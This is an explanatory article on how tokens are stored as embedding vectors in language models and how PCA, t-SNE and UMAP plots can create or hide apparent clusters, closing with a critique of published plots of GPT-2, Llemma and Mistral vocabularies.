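# Clusters of tokens in language model embeddings, and what PCA and t-SNE plots can show

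## Token embeddings and what counts as a cluster

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. These pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words, numerals, punctuation marks, or single bytes. Neural networks compute with numbers, so the model stores a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers for each token, called the token embedding, and starts each computation from those lists. Training sets the numbers. Each list marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Researchers have looked at where the points lie, often by flattening them to two dimensions with methods such as PCA and t-SNE. The plots seem to show groups, with capitalised words in one place and numerals in another. Whether the points form such groups in the original space depends on what a token is, which list of numbers someone plotted,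 and what "group" means.

### From text to a row of numbers

A tokenizer, a program separate from the model, splits text into tokens. Most current tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which is summarised in lecture slides from the University of Washington. The algorithm finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a body of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and counts again. The tokenizer for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, started from the 256 possible byte values, which can spell any string in any script (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). After 50,000 merges and the addition of a marker for the end of a document, its vocabulary had 50,257 tokens.

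This procedure depends only on frequency. A capital D and a small d are different bytes, and a leading space is a byte too, so "dog", " dog", "Dog" and " Dog" can be four separate tokens. "DOG" gets its own entry only if its letters occur together often enough; otherwise the tokenizer assembles it from pieces such as "D" and "OG". Radford and colleagues noticed that the plain algorithm also used vocabulary slots for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between different kinds of character. They made an exception for spaces because it compresses text better, which is why so many words are in the vocabulary both with and without a leading space.

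*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains that each token has a number, which is used to look up one row of the embedding matrix, a table with V rows (one per token) and d columns. In the smallest GPT-2, V is 50,257 and d is 768, so the matrix has 38.6 million entries. Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, has about 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, or 131 million entries. Vocabularies have since grown, and Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens.

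Many of the tokens in any such vocabulary are symbols or parts of words. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 tokens of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, into 200 groups with an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. Of these groups, 59 contained only symbols and word parts. A rare word, including a rare slur, may have no row of its own, only rows for its fragments. Similarly, a frequent year may be one token while a less frequent number of the same length is split into two.

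A token's nearest neighbours are often spelling variants of the same word. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, looked up the nearest neighbours of "run" in six models of between 135 million and 671 billion parameters. They were mostly "run" again, with a capital, a leading space or a full stop attached, and did not include "running", "runner" or "ran". Over the two word families that gave the cleanest measurement, about two thirds of the five nearest neighbours were variants of this kind. Two families are too small a sample to rely on the exact share, but the pattern appeared in all six models. A tight knot of points may therefore be one word several times over. Whether capitalised and lower-case tokens separate may also depend on the scale. "Run" lies right beside "run", but Grindrod and Grindrod found many larger groups in RoBERTa that were all capitalised or all lower-case.

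Before training, the matrix holds random numbers, and "dog" is no nearer to "Dog" than to "parliament". During training the model predicts real text token by token, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If a token hardly ever occurs in the text, its row tends to move little. *Mapping the semantic void*, an essay on the open model GPT-J, describes several dozen tokens, " SolidGoldMagikarp" among them, that probably stayed close to their random starting points for this reason. Many of them lie unusually close to the average of all the embeddings, which makes them neighbours even though they have no meaning in common.

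### Distance and angle

"Near" has two usual definitions. The Euclidean distance between vectors a and b is the length of the straight line between their end points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine similarity compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product a·b divided by the product of the two lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

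The two can give different nearest neighbours. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and three tokens had the embeddings A = (3, 1), B = (9, 2) and C = (1, 2).

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 6.08 | 0.99 |
| A and C | 2.24 | 0.71 |

By distance, A's nearest neighbour is C. By cosine it is B, which points almost the same way as A but is about three times as long. The link between the measures is the identity

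distance² = |a|² + |b|² − 2|a||b| × cosine,

so if all vectors had the same length, both measures would rank neighbours identically.

Cosine also depends on where the origin lies. In GPT-J the embeddings have a length of about 2, but their average lies 1.718 from the origin. Two tokens drawn at random would therefore have a cosine of roughly 0.74, even if they are unrelated. Shravan found the average cosine between tokens to be 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M and 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3, and for that reason subtracted the mean vector before searching for neighbours. A raw cosine of 0.5 is near the average in SmolLM2-135M but far above it in DeepSeek-V3. Subtracting the mean leaves Euclidean distances unchanged.

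### Three kinds of vector

The embedding matrix has one row for "bank", whatever the sentence. The model's layers then mix in information from the surrounding tokens, so the vector at the position of "bank" soon differs between a river bank and a bank loan. These later vectors are called contextual embeddings, and findings about them do not carry over to the rows of the matrix. Papers differ in what they call the rows. Grindrod and Grindrod call them static embeddings, while Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, call them base embeddings and reserve "static" for older word vectors such as Word2Vec.

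The output matrix, at the end of the model, also has one vector per token. The model takes the dot product of its last internal vector with each of these to get a score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output. Sharing saves memory, which matters most in small models. In the Pythia family, which keeps the matrices separate, the two together make up 73.4% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model and 9.2% in the 2.8-billion one. The Qwen3 models fit this pattern, with a shared matrix in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separate matrices from 8 billion upwards. Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-V3 also keep two matrices.

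A plot of GPT-2's embeddings therefore shows something different from a plot of Mistral's input rows. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two training runs of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. Once each pair of matrices was aligned with a linear map, the shared rows had an average cosine of 0.719 with the separate output rows and only 0.525 with the separate input rows. The comparison used one run of each kind, on different versions of the training data, but comparisons in other model families showed the same tendency. The cause seems to be a stronger training signal from the output side. In a further run with a shared matrix, about 70% of the signal came from that side over the first 1,000 steps. In the model with separate matrices, the input rows still had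 an average cosine of 0.87 with their random starting positions after 20,000 steps, compared with 0.56 for the output rows.

The matrices also differ in the lengths of their rows. After 10,000 steps, the rows of the separate input matrix all had lengths of around 0.8 to 1.0. In the output matrix and the shared matrix, length rose with token frequency but fell again for the most common tokens. Tokens in a shared matrix can therefore be Euclidean neighbours partly because they have similar frequencies.

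*Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in models with separate input and output matrices, a token's input and output vectors are largely at right angles. Two matrices that start from independent random numbers wouldn't be expected to use the same axes, but they could still arrange tokens in similar groups. Comparing the matrices after alignment is therefore more informative. Lopardo and colleagues did this for OLMo's input and output rows and found a moderate similarity of 0.574.

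### Why prediction should bring similar tokens together

The argument is simplest for the output matrix. Each training step moves the row of the token that came next towards the model's vector for that context, and moves the other rows away in proportion to the probability the model gave them. Training therefore moves the rows of tokens that follow the same contexts in the same directions. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, prove the limiting case, in which tokens u and v are equally probable in every context. A perfect model must then give them equal scores, so the difference between their rows has a dot product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, that difference must be zero, so the two rows are identical.

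Training shapes input rows differently, according to how each token affects predictions about the rest of the text. In a sentence about a glass of water that is half empty, replacing "empty" with "full" hardly changes the odds that the missing noun is "glass", so a model can give the two words similar input rows. Training favors similar rows for interchangeable words, and antonyms like "empty" and "full" are often as interchangeable as synonyms. Bertolotti and Cazzola also have a theorem for input rows, but it covers a network with a single attention layer, and its bound on the distance between rows is loose.

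Real models are imperfect and real tokens are never exactly interchangeable. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, handles the approximate case, again for the vectors that produce the output scores. Let D be the Euclidean distance between two tokens' vectors, and let H be the Hellinger distance between the contexts in which they occur, which is 0 for identical contexts and 1 for contexts that never overlap. Then

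√(1 − exp(−b²D²/8)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²D²/8)) + √(ε/p),

where ε is the model's average prediction error, p is the frequency of the rarer token, and b and B are constants that depend on how the context vectors spread out. With a small error, tokens with similar contexts must be close and tokens with different contexts must be apart. But H never exceeds 1, so the inequality has no content unless ε is smaller than p. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens the average frequency is about 0.00002. The theorem gives a good reason to expect order among common tokens, and guarantees very little about the long tail of rare ones.

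The contexts in which a token appears reflect both its grammar and its meaning. Any past participle can follow "she has already", but whether a noun fits after "she poured the" also depends on its meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extracted groups of tokens from two small datasets, each with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 short contexts. Most groups were grammatical, such as past-tense verbs and prepositions, but some contained months or numbers. Groups from the embeddings of the full GPT-2 were based more on meaning, which they attribute to its richer training text. Because the distance between embeddings reflects both kinds of similarity, a group of nearby tokens may share a part of speech, a topic, or some mixture.

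### A cluster, a direction and a picture

The sentence "capitalised words form a cluster" can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A class of tokens is a cluster if its members are closer to one another than to other tokens in the full space. Testing this requires choosing a distance measure and a scale, and the case of "Run" and "run" shows how much the scale can matter. The model's predictions also don't fully determine the distances. Wang points out that if we stretch or skew all the output vectors and compensate for the change in the context vectors, every prediction stays the same, but a token's nearest neighbours can change.

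Linear separability requires only that there be some direction along which all members of the class score above a threshold and all other tokens score below it. The members may differ by any amount in every other direction, and stretching or skewing the space does not destroy the property. *Mapping the semantic void* describes an experiment on first letters in GPT-J that found 26 directions, one per letter, such that the direction making the smallest angle with a token's embedding gave the right first letter 98% of the time. Words that start with "s" can still be in different clusters. In RoBERTa, at least, " shirt" falls among clothes, " soldiers" among military terms and " solar" among words for space and science. A separating direction is also easy to find when there are few tokens, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can split any 4,097 points in general position into any two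 groups, even groups chosen at random. The direction counts as evidence only if it also sorts tokens that were not used to find it. A cluster may also have no separating direction, since no flat boundary can separate a group of points in the middle of a ball from the points around it.

A visible group is a set of dots that lie close together in a plot. The plot replaces the 768 or 4,096 coordinates of each token embedding with two, so the distances between dots depend on how the method computes those two.

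## How PCA and t-SNE reduce thousands of dimensions to two

PCA projects the token embeddings onto the plane in which they are most spread out. t-SNE records only which tokens are near each other, then searches for a two-dimensional arrangement in which the same tokens are near each other. UMAP is similar to t-SNE.

Two kinds of error matter when looking for clusters in the plot. False neighbours are points that are close together in the plot but far apart in the full space, and missing neighbours are the reverse. PCA produces many false neighbours but can't separate points that are close in the full space, while t-SNE and UMAP make both kinds of error.

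### PCA

PCA goes back to papers by Karl Pearson (1901) and Harold Hotelling (1933). In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) write that the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they could find dates from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles.

PCA first averages the n token embeddings and subtracts the average from each, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. This step matters when the average embedding lies far from the origin, as it does in GPT-J. Without it, GPT-J's first direction would point roughly at the average and account for about three quarters of the sum of squares, but show very little about how tokens differ.

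Next comes the search for the direction along which the centred points vary most. The coordinate of token i along a unit vector w is the dot product xᵢ·w, and w₁ is the unit vector that makes the variance of these n coordinates as large as possible. Then w₂ does the same among all directions at right angles to w₁, and so on until there are d directions. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, gives all of them at once:

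X = U S Wᵀ.

Here X is the table of centred embeddings, the columns of W are the directions w₁, w₂ and so on, and S has the numbers s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The variance along wₖ is sₖ²/n.

Finally, the plot puts token i at the point (xᵢ·w₁, xᵢ·w₂) and leaves out the other 766 coordinates, or 4,094 for Mistral 7B. The procedure is not random, so repeated runs give the same plot, except that an axis may be mirrored because −w₁ is as valid a direction as w₁.

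### How much of the distances a PCA plot keeps

Explained variance is the share of the total variance that lies along the plotted directions:

(s₁² + s₂²) / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_d²).

Explained variance is also the share of the average squared distance between pairs of tokens that the plot preserves. The squared distance between two tokens is |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ. When this is averaged over all pairs, the dot products cancel because the centred points sum to zero. That leaves twice the average squared length, which is twice the total variance. The dots in the plot also average to zero, so their average squared distance is twice their own variance. Dividing the average for the plot by the average for the original points therefore gives the explained variance.

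Three made-up tokens, A = (3, 1), B = (9, 2) and C = (1, 2), can serve as a check. PCA reduces them from two dimensions to one and keeps 98.3% of their variance.

| Pair | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 37 | 36.4 |
| A and C | 5 | 3.8 |
| B and C | 64 | 63.9 |
| Sum | 106 | 104.2 |

The ratio of the sums is 98.3%, as expected. But the squared distance between A and C shrinks by 23%, while that between B and C barely changes. Explained variance is an average, so a particular pair can lose much more of its distance than the overall figure suggests.

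A PCA plot that captures 5% of the variance therefore keeps 5% of the average squared distance between tokens, so a typical distance shrinks to about 22% of its true length (the square root of 0.05). If the missing 95% is spread evenly over all pairs, two tokens whose dots coincide are still about 97% as far apart in the full embedding space as a typical pair.

Such low figures are common. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each turned into 768 numbers by a language model, and the first two components carried 6.6% of the variance. The PCA plot showed no clear groups, while t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same vectors showed groups that matched topics such as video games and mathematics. For a set of mouse brain cells, whose data had already been reduced to 50 components, the share was 49.1%, and PCA clearly showed three major classes of cell.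 A low share doesn't show that the data lack groups, and even 5% is far more than the 0.26% that a random plane in 768 dimensions would keep on average.

The directions w₁ to w_d are at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two tokens is the sum of their squared differences along all d directions. A PCA plot keeps only two of these terms. The omitted terms can't be negative, so the plot never increases a distance. However, it creates false neighbours whenever two tokens differ mainly along omitted directions. For example, in a plot of 3,450 human genotypes, de Bodt and colleagues found individuals who overlapped with others on the first two components but separated from them along the third.

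Two tokens a distance δ apart in the full space are at most δ apart in a PCA plot. But if the plot carries 5% of the variance, a pair at half the typical distance in the full space could land more than twice as far apart as a typical pair of dots. The limit is only useful for pairs that are much closer in the full space. The ranking of neighbours can also change, since tokens from elsewhere in that space may land between two that are close.

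If a straight line separates two groups in a PCA plot, a flat boundary also separates them in the full space, where they are at least as far apart. The groups are therefore linearly separable, but they are not necessarily clusters.

### t-SNE: turning distances into neighbour probabilities

In 2002 Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Roweis published a method called Stochastic Neighbor Embedding. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, changed two parts of it and gave the new version its present name. The algorithm begins in the full space by centring a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, on each token i. The height of the curve at another token j, divided by the sum of its heights at all tokens other than i, gives the probability

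p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²).

The width σᵢ differs from token to token. The user sets it indirectly, by choosing a perplexity, which is 2 to the power H, where

H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

is the entropy of token i's probabilities in bits. If a token had exactly 30 equally likely neighbours and no others, the perplexity would be 30. For each token, the program tries different widths until the perplexity matches the chosen value. Van der Maaten and Hinton recommended values between 5 and 50, and most software now uses 30.

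Suppose a token has four neighbours at squared distances 1, 1, 4 and 9, and 2σ² is 1. The heights of the curve are exp(−1) = 0.368 twice, exp(−4) = 0.018 and exp(−9) = 0.0001, which add up to 0.754. Dividing each height by this sum gives the probabilities in the middle column. The last column shows the result for a wider curve.

| Squared distance | Probability if 2σ² = 1 | Probability if 2σ² = 10 |
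| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.0002 | 0.14 |
| Perplexity | 2.2 | 3.8 |

With the narrow curve, the token effectively has two neighbours, plus a third that carries little weight. Setting the perplexity to 3.8 produces the wide curve, which gives even the most distant of the four neighbours enough weight to matter.

The formula depends only on the ratio of squared distance to 2σ². If all four neighbours were ten times as far away, the program would choose a curve ten times as wide, and the probabilities would be the same. This step therefore removes all information about how densely the tokens are packed around token i.

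Next, the algorithm merges the two probabilities for each pair into one number,

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n,

which is symmetric and sums to 1 over all pairs. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this average with outliers in mind. A token far away from everything might appear in no other token's list of neighbours, but its own list still counts, so the pᵢⱼ involving it add up to at least 1/2n. That keeps its position from being arbitrary. It also means that t-SNE pulls an isolated token towards its nearest neighbours however distant they are, which is one source of false neighbours.

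### t-SNE: laying out the dots

In the plane, each token i has a dot at position yᵢ. The similarity of two dots is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Z,

where Z is the sum of (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹ over all pairs, so that the qᵢⱼ also sum to 1. This curve, a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, gives t-SNE its "t". It falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. The Gaussian exp(−distance²) drops to 1% of its peak at a distance of 2.1, whereas the t-curve gets there only at 9.9.

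t-SNE uses the slower curve because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, while doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024. A token can therefore have far more moderately distant tokens around it in the full space than a plot can fit at the right distance. The 2002 method used a Gaussian in the plane too, and the many weak attractions between these tokens pulled the dots together in the middle. With the t-curve, a moderate distance in the full space corresponds to a much larger one in the plot, so the crowded tokens can move outwards.

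The algorithm then looks for positions that make the qᵢⱼ resemble the pᵢⱼ. Its measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

C = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

This loss function mainly penalises plots for separating true neighbours, and much less for placing distant tokens together. If a pair of true neighbours has p = 0.1 but the plot places them far apart, with q = 0.001, the pair adds 0.1 × log(100) = 0.46 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If the values are reversed, so that distant tokens sit side by side, the pair adds 0.001 × log(0.01), or about −0.005, which slightly lowers the sum. The only penalty for this second error is indirect, because the qᵢⱼ must sum to 1 and similarity given to this pair is not available for others. Plots still separate some true neighbours, because neighbourhoods with many dimensions can't be flattened into a plane intact.

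To reduce the cost, the program moves the dots in many small steps (1,000 of them in the original experiments), each against the gradient

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²).

Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to a set of springs. If pᵢⱼ is greater than qᵢⱼ, the dots are too far apart and the spring pulls them together. If it is smaller, the spring pushes them apart. The formula splits into an attraction that depends on pᵢⱼ and a repulsion that depends on qᵢⱼ. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) report in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* that modern programs compute p(j|i) only for a token's nearest neighbours, three times as many as the perplexity, and set the rest to zero. At the usual perplexity of 30, a GPT-2 token's 90 nearest neighbours attract it, as do any other tokens that count it among their own 90. All 50,256 other tokens repel it, including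 the ones that attract it.

The 2008 t-SNE program compared every point with every other and was impractical much beyond 10,000 points. Most vocabularies are larger than that. Van der Maaten (2014), in *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*, approximated the gradient, which reduced the computation for n points from order n² to order n log n and made it practical to plot whole vocabularies.

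### Early exaggeration and the starting positions

At the start, the dots are crowded around the origin, and tokens that belong together may be on opposite sides. To bring them together, t-SNE temporarily multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps, and the current default is 12 for 250 steps. The qᵢⱼ still sum to 1 and can't match the enlarged values, so attraction dominates. Tokens with shared neighbours gather into tight clumps with empty space between them, and whole clumps can move past one another. When the factor returns to 1, attraction weakens relative to repulsion and the clumps spread out.

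The final positions of the clumps in a t-SNE plot depend on the starting positions of the dots, which the original program chose at random. The cost function has many local minima, arrangements that no small step can improve, so different starts can lead to different plots. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered this a minor problem because the quality of the solutions varied little from run to run. But two plots can have almost the same cost with their groups in quite different places, because the cost depends very little on pairs of dots that are far apart.

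Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, warned that naive use of t-SNE often misrepresents the large-scale structure of the data, and recommended starting from the PCA plot. Many programs now shrink the PCA plot to a tiny size and start t-SNE from there. The groups then tend to keep some of the overall arrangement that PCA gave them, along with its errors about which groups are close together.

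### Axes, sizes, densities and gaps

The algorithm explains why several features that catch the eye in a t-SNE plot have no fixed meaning.

The function that t-SNE minimizes depends only on the distances between dots, so rotating or mirroring the plot doesn't change the function's value. The plot's axes therefore don't correspond to particular directions in the full space. In a PCA plot, however, the horizontal axis is w₁, and anyone can look up which of the original dimensions contribute to it. De Bodt and colleagues advise labelling PCA axes with their explained variance and leaving t-SNE axes without labels or tick marks.

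A group's size and density in a t-SNE plot do not reflect its size and density in the original space, because t-SNE fits a separate σᵢ to each token. If two groups of 500 tokens have the same shape but one is ten times as wide, and both are so isolated that all of their tokens' neighbours are inside the group, their pᵢⱼ are identical. The loss function therefore does not favour drawing one larger than the other. A group's area in the plot tends to reflect how many tokens it has, because more dots repelling one another need more room.

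The gaps between groups in a t-SNE plot are unreliable for two reasons. First, groups that share no neighbours only repel each other, and the formula doesn't use the true distance between them. At long range the repulsion falls with the cube of the distance, so the groups drift apart ever more slowly, and the final gap depends on the other groups in the way and on when the program stops. Second, the t-curve stretches the gaps between groups that do share neighbours. In the worked example, the neighbours were at distances 1, 2 and 3. If the nearest ones are drawn at distance 1, matching the ratios of the probabilities exactly would put the others at about 6.3 and 77. Real plots don't go that far, because a pair with a probability of 0.0002 has almost no weight in the cost function and no layout in a plane can match every pair at once. But the bias is always towards wider gaps, and theorems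 exist on how far such distortions can go.

Böhm and colleagues showed how much a t-SNE plot depends on the balance between attractive and repulsive forces. They ran t-SNE on the same 70,000 images of handwritten digits, the MNIST dataset, with different exaggeration factors, each applied for the whole run. With a factor of 1, which is ordinary t-SNE, the ten digits formed separate groups with little white space between them. With a factor of 4, the groups shrank, the white space grew, and 4, 7 and 9 came together as a larger group, as did 3, 5 and 8. With a factor of 30, all the groups were connected.

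t-SNE preserves each point's nearest neighbours fairly well. De Bodt and colleagues measured the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that were still among its ten nearest in the plot. t-SNE did best of six methods on this measure across four datasets, while PCA and another method that aims to preserve distances did best on the correlation between true and plotted distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that, for 6,000 MNIST digits, guessing a digit from its nearest neighbour was wrong 5.75% of the time in the original 784 dimensions and 5.13% of the time in the plot, which they made with a variant of t-SNE that also drew on the other 54,000 images. They estimated that the digits vary in only about ten independent ways and warned that the method might do worse on data with many more.

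### Running PCA before t-SNE

Many t-SNE plots are made from data that PCA has already reduced. Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced all their datasets to 30 dimensions with PCA, to save computing time and suppress noise, and Böhm and colleagues reduced MNIST to 50. This step is separate from using PCA to set the starting positions, because it determines the distances t-SNE works from.

The share of variance that PCA keeps shows how risky it is to run PCA before t-SNE. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) gives an example with 864 cells, in which PCA cut 5,431 dimensions to 500 and kept 88% of the variance, so the average squared distance between cells fell by only 12%. If PCA discards a large share, it creates false neighbours, which t-SNE can't detect because its input lacks the dimensions in which they differ. De Bodt and colleagues also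 caution that PCA can change the result when it discards much of the variance.

The risk that PCA discards real structure in token embeddings depends on how evenly the variance is spread. If it were spread perfectly evenly over 768 dimensions, the first 50 components would carry 6.5% of it. Small groups are especially likely to be lost. Suppose 100 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens form a tight group, and its centre is as far from the centre of the other tokens as a typical token is from the mean. That separation accounts for only about 0.2% of the total variance. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it could easily drop the one that sets the group apart. But if the dropped directions hold mostly noise, the neighbours found after PCA are more reliable than those in the original embeddings. A plot that uses this step is hard to judge unless its maker reports how many components were kept and how much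 variance they carried.

### What UMAP does differently

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derived their method from topology, but they also describe it as a way of drawing a graph. The program links each token to its k nearest neighbours and gives the link from i to j the weight

exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where d is the distance and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. The program picks σᵢ so that the weights of token i's links add up to log₂ k, which evens out differences in density much as perplexity does. Where the link from i to j has weight a and the link back has weight b, the merged link gets a + b − ab. If a and b are the chances that each link exists, this is the chance that at least one of them does.

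In the plane, UMAP compares each weight v with a similarity w that falls with distance, and reduces the cross-entropy

Σ [v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − w))].

The part with v pulls linked tokens together, and the part with 1 − v pushes unlinked ones apart. With the usual default settings, the main differences from t-SNE are as follows.

| | t-SNE | UMAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours per token | 90 (three times the perplexity) | 15 |
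| Similarity in the plane | 1/(1 + distance²), divided by the sum over all pairs | 1/(1 + a·distance²ᵇ), with a ≈ 1.6 and b ≈ 0.9 |
| Repulsion | From all other dots | From 5 random dots for each attraction |
| Starting positions | Random or PCA | Laplacian eigenmaps |

UMAP plots usually have tighter groups and more white space than t-SNE plots. Böhm and colleagues traced this to UMAP's random sampling of repulsive forces, which makes the total repulsion much weaker. When they replaced UMAP's link weights with yes-or-no links and set the parameters a and b to 1, the plot of MNIST hardly changed. Multiplying the attraction in t-SNE by about 4 produced a similar plot. The wide gaps that make groups in UMAP plots look clearly separated therefore come mostly from the balance between attraction and repulsion.

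Even the sharpness of the groups depends on how UMAP sets its step size. Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, found that at full step size, two linked dots less than about 1.07 apart overshoot each other and end up farther apart. UMAP avoids this by shrinking its steps to zero over the run. On MNIST, the average distance between linked dots was 0.56 with shrinking steps and 1.71 without.

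McInnes and colleagues suggested that UMAP captures more of the large-scale structure than t-SNE. Later work attributes most of that advantage to the starting positions. UMAP normally starts from Laplacian eigenmaps, a layout that keeps linked points as close as possible without collapsing them all into one spot. In experiments by Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman, summarised in *Statistical embedding* (2021), UMAP preserved large-scale structure as poorly as t-SNE when both started from random positions, and t-SNE with a PCA start did as well as ordinary UMAP. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) proposes that this happens because each UMAP step adjusts a single link, so the steps can refine the large-scale layout they start with but can't create one.

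UMAP's axes have no specific meaning, and its creators regard the setting for the minimum distance between dots as "essentially aesthetic". They also warn that UMAP can find structure in noise, much as people see constellations among the stars. UMAP has the practical advantage of accepting any measure of distance, including cosine, which its creators used for three million word and phrase vectors. PCA and standard t-SNE work with Euclidean distance, so the influence of token frequency on distances in a shared matrix also affects their plots.

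*Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* compares PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots of the roughly 30,000 token embeddings in BERT, Google's 2018 model. In the PCA plot, the number tokens stick out of the main cloud. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, they form distinct groups, and numerals that denote recent years lie along a curve. t-SNE placed the various kinds of number closer to one another than UMAP did, but neither plot shows which layout is closer to the original arrangement in 768 dimensions.

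## What plots of whole vocabularies have shown

Several published plots come from a group at the research company Galois and at American University, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Dey, Robinson and colleagues report one finding for each of three open models in their 2025 poster, *Investigating Knowledge Closure of Large Language Models via Token Embeddings*. Capitalised words form groups in Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics. Numerals gather in one area in Pythia 6.9B. In Mistral 7B, tokens with toxic language do not cluster, "unlike other related tokens".

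That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the poster compares toxic words in Mistral with capitals in a second model and numerals in a third. Its text doesn't mention any class of tokens that does form a group in Mistral. Toxic words could also share a direction without forming a visible group.

The poster gives too little detail for a reader to check these findings. The group used PCA and t-SNE but didn't explain in the text how they combined them. They may have run t-SNE on the output of PCA, or made a separate plot with each. That matters because only a gap in a PCA plot guarantees a flat boundary between the groups in the full space. The text also omits the explained variance, so a reader can't tell how much of the original distances PCA preserved. It omits the perplexity and the random seed, which a reader would need to redraw the plots and check whether the toxic tokens would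 scatter again in another run. The toxic tokens aren't listed either, so nobody else can colour the same ones.

An earlier paper from the group, *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis* (Dey, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), reduced the embeddings of GPT-2 and Llemma to 50 dimensions with PCA and then to two with t-SNE, at a perplexity of 40. They chose the number of PCA dimensions and the perplexity after a brief search, and found the results "qualitatively similar" across runs. The poster's plots may have been made the same way. The paper doesn't say how they compared values in the search, and if they preferred values that gave clear groups, the search itself would favour plots with clear groups. The paper also doesn't report how much of the variance the 50 components kept, which matters most for Llemma, where PCA discarded 4,046 of 4,096 dimensions.

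### Numerals in GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral

In the GPT-2 plot, most of the 50,257 tokens form one large mass with no visible divisions, and a few smaller groups stand apart from it. When Dey and colleagues coloured every numeral, the vast majority were in an "archipelago" on the right. In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) made their own t-SNE plot of GPT-2 and marked one region for the numerals.

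The descriptions of these plots don't quite agree. Dey and colleagues write that the group on the right contains only numerals. Robinson and colleagues write in a caption that all of GPT-2's numerals are in the marked region, but in the main text they write that a few lie elsewhere and that the region also contains other tokens. The main text is more specific and probably more accurate.

Even so, the evidence for this group is better than for Llemma's capitals. Colouring a whole class shows both how much of the group belongs to the class and how much of the class is in the group. The 2024 plot shows only the first for the capitals. Dey and colleagues drew a boundary around a visible group and labelled it as capitalised tokens, but they don't say how many capitalised tokens lie outside it.

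Robinson and colleagues argue that GPT-2's numeral region is very unlikely to consist of several separate pieces in the full space. Their reason is that t-SNE is continuous, so tokens that are near each other in the full space stay near each other in the plot. But t-SNE only assigns positions to a finite set of points, and it does separate some true neighbours. They are more careful about Mistral. Its plot looks more broken up than the other two, but they warn that this may not be representative.

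They also counted the tokens that contain a numeric character.

| Model | All tokens | Tokens with a numeric character | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 1,694 | 3.4% |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 44 | 0.14% |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 31 | 0.10% |

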